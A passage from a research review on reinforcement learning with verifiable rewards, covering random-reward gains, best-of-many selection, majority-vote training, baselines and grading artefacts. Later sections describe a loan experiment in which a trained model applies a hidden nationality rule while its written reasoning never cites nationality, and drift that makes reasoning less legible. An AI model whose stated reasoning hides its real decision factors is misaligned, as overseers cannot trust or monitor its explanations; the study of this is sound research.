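The estimated lower bound on the gain is 26.8 points for the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The checkpoint at 13 billion tokens changed by −11.8 points on average, which gives no useful bound if the family also allows leaving the model unchanged, because that guarantees a gain of zero.

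### Why the coins cannot reveal the correct answers

Mao and colleagues prove two statements about random rewards. The first concerns a single reward. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ whether the response is correct, $X_t$ the prompt and $H_t$ the training history so far. If the reward is an independent coin flip, then

$$I(R_t;C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing how the coin landed doesn't help predict whether the response was correct.

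The second statement covers the whole run. Suppose two copies of a checkpoint are trained with identical random draws but different answer keys, one giving Victor's change as 60 dollars and the other as 61. Both copies start with the same parameters and receive the same prompt, so they produce the same response. They then get the same reward from the coin flip and make the same update, so their parameters are still identical at the next step, and so on until the end of the run. Since changing the answer key doesn't change the trained model, the training can't have used the key.

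The proof leaves open that the model could learn from the prompts and from its own responses, and that random changes could happen to improve it. It doesn't show that the finished skill was already there before training. It also covers only what happens during the run, which leaves out how the settings were chosen. Before the main experiments, Mao and colleagues did 1,224 exploratory runs and used the graded results to choose the learning rate and other settings.

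### Best runs and average runs

The 68.5% score with random tokens is the best of 32 runs, and the 86.5% score with unrelated exam questions is the best of 16. Picking the best run requires grading every run against the correct answers, so both scores depend on those answers even if no run used them in training.

The next table shows the coin-flip results for all 12 mid-training checkpoints, with eight runs from each.

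| Tokens into mid-training | Score before | Average after | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 9 billion | 19.0% | 22.6% | 78.0% |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| 17 billion | 19.5% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | 39.3% | 89.5% |
| 26 billion | 23.5% | 14.8% | 32.5% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| 34 billion | 14.5% | 23.9% | 40.5% |
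| 38 billion | 21.0% | 22.5% | 82.0% |
| 42 billion | 11.5% | 31.9% | 81.5% |
| 47 billion | 18.5% | 21.9% | 67.5% |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Average | 18.5% | 22.2% | 56.0% |

Across all 96 runs, random rewards raised the average score by 3.7 points, but 56 runs ended lower than they started. The average score tripled when only the best runs were counted. Only three checkpoints gained more than ten points on average. The last checkpoint lost 6.7 points, which fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards did not help the finished OLMo2-7B.

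Most of the gap between mid-training and pretraining checkpoints existed before random-reward training. Mao and colleagues report that mid-training checkpoints scored 17.3 points higher on average after this training, but they were already 14.9 points ahead before it. The average gain was 3.7 points for mid-training checkpoints and 1.3 points for pretraining ones.

A maximum also depends on how many runs someone does. With eight runs on real problems, the last mid-training checkpoint reached at most 23.5%. Mao and colleagues later did 24 more, and the best reached 78%. The average hardly moved, from 13.8% to 14.0%. Two of the 32 runs ended above 50%. If that reflects the true rate, the chance of seeing at least one such run is

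$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{8}\approx40\%\ \text{with 8 runs,}\qquad 1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{32}\approx87\%\ \text{with 32.}$$

Someone looking only at maxima could place the same checkpoint in the receptive stage after eight runs and in the autodidactic stage after 32 runs.

Udandarao, Albanie and colleagues (2025) found that scores on mathematical reasoning benchmarks are highly sensitive to random seeds and prompt formatting. Luck in testing can't explain the scores of the best OLMo runs, though, because the standard error on 200 problems is at most 3.5 points. The models from those runs did solve many more of the test problems, but picking out those models required the answers to the problems.

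Mao and colleagues recognise this problem. They define the random-reward gain as an average, publish the final score of every reinforcement-learning run, and describe a maximum as a score that at least one run attained, not as typical performance or a ceiling. They also prove a limit on how much information the choice can add. If $V$ is the answer key and $C_K$ the run chosen from $N$ candidates, then

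$$I(V;C_K)\le\log_2N.$$

Choosing the best of eight runs provides three bits of information, and choosing the best of 32 provides five, far less than a full answer key contains. The paper points out that this doesn't limit the improvement, since a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. Even so, its main charts of the three stages plot maxima, and its abstract gives only the best runs for the two checkpoints that start at 3.5%.

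Random changes followed by selection can be an effective training method. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 versions of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, kept the 50 that did best on labelled examples and let them vote on each answer. This matched or beat GRPO in most of their tests. They found that most random changes raise accuracy on some tasks, and suggest this may partly explain the gains from spurious rewards. Some of their own gains came from formatting. On GSM8K, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 19.0 points from corrected formats and 12.3 from newly correct answers.

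Random changes can raise a model's score without altering its parameters. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) gave each version of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. With selection and voting, the MATH-500 score rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the noise was added to the parameters. This result is only partly comparable with that of Mao and colleagues, who chose from far fewer candidates and used no voting. Still, a search with labelled examples can gain this much from changes that carry no information about the task.

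However, picking the best of many runs yields a high score only if some run reached one. None of the 200 coin-flip runs from pretraining checkpoints ended above 27.5%, while 15 of the 96 from mid-training reached at least 50%. With random tokens, the best of 32 runs scored 68.5% with the instruction, and the best of 32 scored 23% without it. Comparing maxima across equal numbers of runs shows that some conditions make large improvements possible, but not that a model reliably improves itself.

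Choosing when to stop a run would also require the answer key. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 scored at least 50% on one or more of the scheduled tests, but only 15 still did at the end. In the earlier batch, Mao and colleagues gave five runs correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random coin-flip rewards for the remaining 450. Two of these runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1% and 3%.

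The best run's score is most misleading on a task in which the model reads facts about invented people and answers where one of them lives. The average score fell after random-reward training at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, so none of them was autodidactic on this task by the definition of $\Delta_{\text{rand}}$. The checkpoint at 5 billion tokens into mid-training, for example, scored 55% before random-reward training and 18.2% on average afterwards, although its best run reached 81%. Mao and colleagues see a similar pattern of stages here because the best runs reached about 80% from three of the four checkpoints.

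The average arithmetic score did rise substantially in OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the series. Eight runs with coin-flip rewards, all starting from a checkpoint 100 billion tokens into mid-training, raised it from 30% to 47.7%. Four of the runs gained more than ten points, and the final scores ranged from 4% to 90%.

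## What random-reward results imply for claims that reinforcement learning improved a model

Random rewards have raised a benchmark score by 21 points, so a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the reward taught the model anything. To support that claim, researchers need to show that the reward produced an improvement that a random reward or a better prompt would not have.

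Even when random rewards improve a model, correct rewards may still teach it something. In the main runs by Shao and colleagues, the model trained with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the one trained with random rewards. That gap is almost three standard errors on a 500-problem test, although it comes from one run of each kind. Correct rewards also helped where random ones did little or nothing, as with OLMo2-7B and the newly generated arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

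### Majority voting instead of an answer key

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The trainer then runs GRPO on 32 of the 64.

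| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% | 83.4% | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% | 73.0% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 52.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 0% |

Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer works as well as using an answer key when that answer is right. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions, yet Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They attribute this to the variety of the model's mistakes. When the most common answer is wrong, most wrong responses still don't match it, so they correctly get a reward of 0.

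The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The untrained model gets 12.9% of its AIME 2024 attempts right, so a reward that was always 0 would be correct about 87% of the time and would teach it nothing. Take a question on which five of 32 responses share the winning wrong answer, two are correct and 25 give other wrong answers. The vote scores 25 of the 32 responses correctly, but it rewards neither of the correct ones. Youden's index is then

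$$J=0-\frac{5}{30}\approx-0.17,$$

so training on this question makes the right answer less likely. The gain must come from questions where the right answer wins the vote, or from something other than correctness.

Part of the gain from rewards based on voting probably comes from the model finishing more of its answers. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle-level ones, so difficulty was evidently not its main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. A response that reaches the limit usually has no answer to vote with, so voting rewards the model for finishing,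 as the incorrect-label reward does.

Training can also raise a model's single-attempt accuracy above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single-attempt accuracy ended more than 20 points higher than that vote's. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to labels that improve as the model does, though unfinished answers may also have made the initial vote unusually inaccurate.

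### Confidence rewards and training on one example

Some methods reward a model for being confident. They give higher rewards to responses that the model considers likely, or they train the model to lower its entropy directly. The two-option problem shows where this leads. If $p$ is the probability of option A and $z$ its log-odds, then

$$\frac{d\mathcal H}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises $z$ when A is the likelier option and lowers it when B is. Without clipping, coin-flip rewards don't systematically push the model towards either option, but lowering the entropy always pushes it towards the likelier one, even when that option is wrong. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that lower entropy alone doesn't improve a model.

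Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single problem with its correct answer. In Shao and colleagues' version of this experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, only three fewer than with the full training set. One problem is unlikely to teach a model how to solve 500 others, but repeated updates on it can change how the model writes all its answers. Lyu (2026) notes in *Same Answer, New Box* that Wang and colleagues got most of their gain when they rewarded format alone, which suggests that the content of the problem mattered little.

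### Re-tests on other models, and how voting collapses

Shao and colleagues tried both TTRL and one-example training on ten models. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models improved about as much as they did with correct answers, but the Llama and OLMo models often did not improve.

Zuo and colleagues reported gains of 20 to 40 points on MATH-500 for their four Qwen2.5 models, and smaller gains of 1 to 18 points for their seven models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. All seven had already received further training after pretraining, whereas the models that Shao and colleagues tested included Llama and OLMo models that had only been pretrained. Interconnects suggests that voting may work on families other than Qwen if the model's votes are reliable enough.

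Rewarding a model's most common answer can make the model worse when that answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more common and wins the next vote more easily. If four of ten responses share a wrong answer and three are correct, each of the four gets an advantage of +1.22 and each correct response gets −0.82. The paper proposes checking answers with an external tool so that the most popular one doesn't win automatically.

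*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about the period in which the correct answer loses its majority. For each problem, its method tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often that answer has changed recently, and uses both to decide when to intervene. Timing matters because voting cannot recover the correct answer once the model has stopped producing it.

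### Models pretrained on known mixtures

Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check exactly which habits reinforcement learning amplified. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on open data. Most of their mixtures combined mathematical documents with one or more sets of solved problems:

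| Set | Size | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Code written by GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code written by Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Words written by Llama3.1-405B |

Each set has a distinctive format, so Zhao and colleagues could tell which one a model was imitating. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Most runs used PPO.

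In less than one pass through the training problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets came to write almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code. Accuracy rose most during this shift. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose by about five points, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end. GRPO also made models settle on one format, but it was less stable.

The format that became dominant during reinforcement learning was not always the most common or the most accurate beforehand. One model was trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet the TinyGSM style became dominant. A second model, trained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, started with similar shares, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. However, the OpenMathInstruct1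 style became dominant, and the model ended up less accurate than the first one.

A model may settle on the format that gives it the most correct answers overall, but this could explain only some of the results. TinyGSM solutions, outnumbered 62 to 28, would need to be more than 2.2 times as accurate to produce more correct answers, which could be true of the first model and false of the second. The rule fails for a one-billion-parameter model that had seen all three sets. It settled on worded solutions, although these were initially its rarest kind and less accurate than TinyGSM solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to answer correctly in words.

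These runs used correct rewards, so they don't test whether random rewards would also select a format. They do show that a model trained with a correct reward can still end up with the worse of two formats. The choice of format was also not the only source of improvement. The one-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, which was not part of its reinforcement learning, and a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM improved even though it had no other format to switch from.

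### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable on some problems but reduces the range they can solve. They compared models before and after training on correct rewards, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher before training than after it, at 128 attempts.

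Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on four fifths of the problems and reduces it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 80%.

Some successes over many attempts are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

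$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx64\%.$$

To check whether correct answers came from guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing evidently explains little of the GSM8K result. In a similar check on AIME 2024, they found valid solutions for five of six problems before training and four of six after, but six problems are too few to compare the models.

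Overall pass@k can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some unsolved ones solvable within 256 attempts but made a larger number unsolvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that every model lost more problems than it gained in total, including one that gained 83 and lost 104. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to borderline problems, where a small sample of rollouts can commit the policy to a wrong approach.

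In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that existing models without reinforcement learning solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. Training can therefore add few newly solved problems on these tests, whatever the model learns.

#### Tasks built to require new skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new skills comes from artificial tasks. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026), a model first learned single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, then was rewarded only for correct final results. After this training, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped at first but soon levelled off. The researchers knew the pretraining data and could check every step, so examples hidden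 in that data can't explain the result.

*From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* likewise reports that models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and found solutions with new structures. They learned to split a problem into balanced parts before they learned long chains of steps, and some kinds of chain remained difficult.

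*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports training a model on families of programming problems that it initially failed in every one of many attempts. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. This can be consistent with the rule that training can only reinforce responses the model already produces, because failing every attempt in a test doesn't mean that the chance of success is zero. A model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail all of 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time. In a training run of 307,000 rollouts, the size of Shao and colleagues' main runs, it would succeed about 31 times, enough for training to build on. Whether training taught the model a new skill or elicited a very rare one is partly a matter of definition.

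In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved models on the separate mathematical skills they practised, but often not on problems that combined those skills. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

#### Agents, starting points and scale

Studies of agents, which search or use tools over several turns, give stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. *KARL* (2026) reports that its trained search agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show that the starting model could not catch up, since the starting models in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent had an advantage at 64 attempts, which came from a small set of difficult problems.

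The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. Bansal and colleagues applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the same checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made its existing answers more reliable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project as a further exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern. ProRL trained for much longer and reports solving problems that the starting model did not solve even with extensive sampling. Lambert argues in Interconnects that small academic runs mostly elicit existing behaviour, but that much larger ones should eventually teach new behaviour, as reinforcement learning did in Go and chess.

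### Gains that shrink with a better baseline

Papers often disagree about how good a model was before training. *Mirage or Method?*, Zuo and colleagues, and a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe all tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500:

| Study | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, correct rewards | 4.8% | 75.9% | +71.0 |
| *Mirage or Method?*, correct rewards | 40.8% | 71.0% | +30.2 |
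| Zuo and colleagues, majority voting | 60.5% | 80.5% | +20.0 |

The final scores are within ten points of each other, while the starting scores differ by 56. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how each group tested the untrained model.

Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers, including the one-example paper and three on confidence rewards, for understated starting scores. They did not retest the trained models, however, and a better test might have raised those models' scores as well.

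Lyu avoided this problem by rescoring the same answers from both models. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response to a question about average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, the model puts the same answer in an answer box. A grading program that reads only boxes marks the first response wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain is 30.6 points with such a program and 9.8 points with Lyu's, which reads answers in either form.

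Lyu applied this method to four pairs of models, each a model with about seven billion parameters and a version of it trained mainly on mathematics problems. Across three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, grading programs copied from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points. Lyu's program measured a gain of only 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models put their answers. This share was 77% when independent language models read the responses, and 79% even when the prompt asked for the answer in a box.

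The result doesn't apply to MATH-500 or GSM8K, where the choice of program hardly mattered because both versions of the models already boxed nearly all their readable answers. The choice also made almost no difference for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe.

Length limits can produce a similar effect. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from on physics and mathematics problems. Much of the gain came from finishing within the token limit, and the starting models closed most of this gap when given more tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, the trained models were more reliable but rarely solved anything new. Yang measured this with only eight attempts per problem. Yang also checked the solutions to problems that only the trained models had solved. In a random sample, nine of the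 ten new reasoning steps that a person confirmed also appeared in the starting models' responses.

### A checklist of controls

Five controls separate most of these explanations:

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Train with random rewards in the same setup | A gain that comes from the updates regardless of the reward | A reward that favours finishing or a format |
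| Repeat both runs with several seeds | One lucky run | A consistent push towards an existing habit |
| Train several model families | A habit peculiar to one family, such as Qwen's Python | A weakness that many models share, such as unfinished answers |
| Test on problems newer than the model | Recall of the test answers | Better use of methods the model already knows |
| Test the untrained model with good prompts, enough tokens and a fair grader | A gain available without training | Abilities that the chosen prompts fail to bring out |

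Suppose a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 74% on MATH-500, a gain of 24.6 points. The untrained model scores 68.8% with placeholder text in its prompt, and the gain over that score is only 5.2 points. Researchers should also test the trained model with such prompts, since its score may rise too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that a short opening such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen3, so adding one word may be enough to produce a good baseline.

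The model trained with the new reward scores 3.2 points higher than the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. The standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, so chance variation in testing could explain it. A second control run with a format reward would show whether the new reward does more than encourage complete, readable answers.

Repeated runs are necessary because random rewards can greatly improve or worsen a model's performance. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends at least three seeds. If the new reward has the same effect as a random one, the chance that all three of its runs beat all three random-reward runs is 1 in 20. With four runs of each, the chance is 1 in 70. This comparison is fair only if researchers report every run and decide in advance when to stop.

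Testing another model family can overturn a conclusion. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on some of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that the method tolerates bad rewards well.

The newer problems should have been published after the model's training data ends, and they should resemble the original test in kind and difficulty. If the new reward improves scores on MATH-500 but not on these problems, the model may have recalled answers. If it improves both equally, recall is unlikely to be the main cause.

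A reward that passes all five tests has probably improved the model, but it may have done so by eliciting an ability the model already had. To test whether it taught a new one, researchers should compare pass@k with equal numbers of attempts and equal token limits, track which problems each model solves, and read the solutions to the newly solved ones. An artificial task with known pretraining data gives a clearer answer than a public benchmark.

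## Behaviour that changes although the reward does not score it

Reinforcement learning can change a model's wording, its tone and how readily it refuses a request, even if the reward depends only on the final answer. Benchmark scores capture only part of what training changes. If a habit has no effect on the answer, a reward that checks answers perfectly provides no more information about that habit than a random reward does.

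### Credit for words that do not affect the answer

If eight of 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, GRPO gives every token in a correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every token in a wrong one −1. Suppose five of the 16 open with "Certainly!", which makes no difference to the answer. If three of those five are correct, the opening gets a net credit of +1, and if only two are, it gets −1. Averaged over all the ways the five openings could fall among the 16 rollouts, the credit is zero, but its standard deviation is about 1.9.

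Youden's index extends to any feature $f$ of a response:

$$J_f=\Pr(r=1\mid f)-\Pr(r=1\mid\text{no }f).$$

If $J_f$ is zero, the reward pushes the phrase's frequency neither up nor down, and the frequency follows the same kind of random walk as in the two-option problem. If $J_f$ is positive, the phrase becomes more common, whether or not it helps. For example, "Certainly!" might appear more often in rollouts that also set out their working clearly, and would then spread along with the clear working. Only comparisons between rollouts for the same prompt matter, because the advantages for each prompt sum to zero, so a phrase does not become more common just because the model uses it mainly on easy problems.

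A habit that changes on mathematics problems can also change on other tasks, because the same parameters produce every response. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that training substantially changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters, across seven algorithms and ten models. But these few changes can affect answers on any subject. How widely a change spreads probably depends on what the prompts have in common, such as the shared instruction in the random-token runs by Mao and colleagues.

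Reinforcement learning seems to cause less collateral change than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared the two at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. They attribute this to its tendency to find solutions close to the starting policy in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With random rewards, every policy earns the same expected reward, so the closest solution is the starting policy. Their explanation therefore gives no reason to expect a change under random rewards, but noise can still cause one.

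### Loan decisions based on nationality

In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to recommend whether to approve invented applications for $5,000 loans. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The correct answer was to approve Canadians and reject Americans, regardless of the other details. The model wrote its reasoning before its recommendation. It could earn up to 2 points for the correct recommendation, plus up to 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for a valid answer. None of these rewards depended on what the reasoning said.

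The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality never appeared in its reasoning as a factor in the decision. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually where it restated the application.

The reasoning had nevertheless changed. One applicant was a 65-year-old Canadian man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called this shortfall a minor concern. When the researchers changed only his nationality, to American, the model wrote that the same shortfall made the risk of default relatively high.

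The researchers tested whether the recommendation depended on the reasoning or the nationality. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in each application, kept the original reasoning and had the model write a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model relied mostly on its reasoning.

In further experiments with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income, the model learned nearly all of the rules. The share of responses that used the relevant attribute to justify the decision changed only modestly. It tended to rise if using the attribute had correlated with correct answers before training, and to fall if it had correlated with wrong ones. The sign of $J_f$ predicts this pattern, even though no reward scored the explanation.

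### Reasoning that outlasts its use

Vestigial reasoning is text that a model keeps writing even though its answer no longer depends on it. The name comes from vestigial organs, which remain after losing their function. A pattern can persist like this if it coincided with reward earlier in training.

Take the rule that approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. This is the opposite of sensible lending, so the untrained model would rarely state it. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts for an applicant with a small deficit, three approve the loan and five reject it. All three approvals call the deficit minor, and so does one of the rejections. Counting only the reward for a correct recommendation, each approval has an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejection about −0.77. The average advantage of the four rollouts that call the deficit minor is

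$$\frac{3\times1.29-0.77}{4}\approx+0.77,$$

and that of the other four is −0.77. Training therefore makes the model more likely to play down deficits. The trained model did so, and it also stressed how small the surplus was when an applicant's income exceeded expenses.

At some point the model may learn to reach the answer directly from the application. The explanation then serves no purpose, but the reward does little to remove it. If each rollout is correct 99.5% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group are correct about 96% of the time, and their equal correctness rewards produce no update. The explanation can therefore persist, like the game-playing agent's useless trip to a corner, although the loan runs included a small KL penalty that would pull the wording weakly back towards the original.

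A later test supports this account. When the trained model had to answer without writing any reasoning, it still followed the nationality rule most of the time. The reasoning was therefore largely unnecessary, although the model relied on it when it was there.

### Objections to the loan experiment

A commenter on the loan report tried to reconcile these results by suggesting that the model bases its decision on the applicant's nationality, writes an excuse for it and then reads the decision back from the excuse. The excuse normally matches the nationality, so training would not push the model to check the nationality again. The commenter argued that the 85% figure came from an unnatural test and would fall with longer or more varied training. The researcher who ran the experiments agreed that the reasoning is a convenient place to store the decision, but replied that the aim was to see what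 this kind of training produces by itself.

The same commenter suggested letting the model continue its reasoning after the switch, and when the researcher did, 75% of recommendations stayed the same, down from 85%. Some responses added a sentence that reversed the earlier argument. When the researcher deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, about 37% stayed the same. The hints about the decision therefore seem to be spread through the text instead of contained in one early phrase.

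Another reader noted that many explanations end by saying whether the applicant is likely to repay, which nearly states the recommendation. On this view, it is surprising that as many as 15% changed. A third questioned whether the results would apply to models trained to reason at length, since the loan task requires no reasoning. The researcher agreed that the training had not made Qwen a better reasoner, but still expected reasoning models to leave out nationality and gender.

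The experiment also used only one model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. It shows how unscored text can change along with a scored decision, but because the loan reward was informative, it does not show how much the text would change through noise alone.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied a more general change in how models write. They define language drift as the distance between a model's output and human language:

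$$\operatorname{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence.

In one example, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. A Llama model trained with reinforcement learning gives the correct answer, $70, but in its reasoning it describes the $100 as "the total cost of the dog". The reward depends only on the answer, so it does not discourage this wording.

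#### How the experiment measured drift

Nobody can compute the human distribution, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. They gave the partial reasoning, without the question, to three small chat models and had them guess the final answer. They counted reasoning as more legible the more often the guesses matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

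One study trained three small pretrained models on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Each combination of model and method had five runs with different seeds, for 30 runs in total. A further test replaced the chat models with the other four runs of the same model and training method, to measure whether runs from the same starting model could still follow one another's reasoning.

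The last two columns of the table give legibility after reinforcement learning minus legibility after supervised fine-tuning, summed over the cut-off points. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller matched the checkpoints as closely as they could on accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Difference, chat models reading | Difference, other runs reading |
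|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less legible to the chat models and to other runs of the same model. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. Qwen's reasoning did not become less legible to the chat models, and the Qwen runs could follow one another's reasoning better than the supervised runs could.

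The odd wording was not simply vestigial. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the probability of the model's original answer fell sharply, by about 0.6 on average for the Llama models trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike the loan model, these models needed their reasoning to reach the answer.

#### New behaviour or noise

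Sullivan and Koller attribute the drift to the discovery of new behaviour. Before training, all three models tended to answer the question and then invent and answer another, and the grader read only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was correct in a further 41% of cases, so about two thirds of its gain could come from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma had few correct first answers and had to nearly triple their combined accuracy. Sullivan and Koller suggest that these two models developed new ways to write while finding new ways to solve problems.

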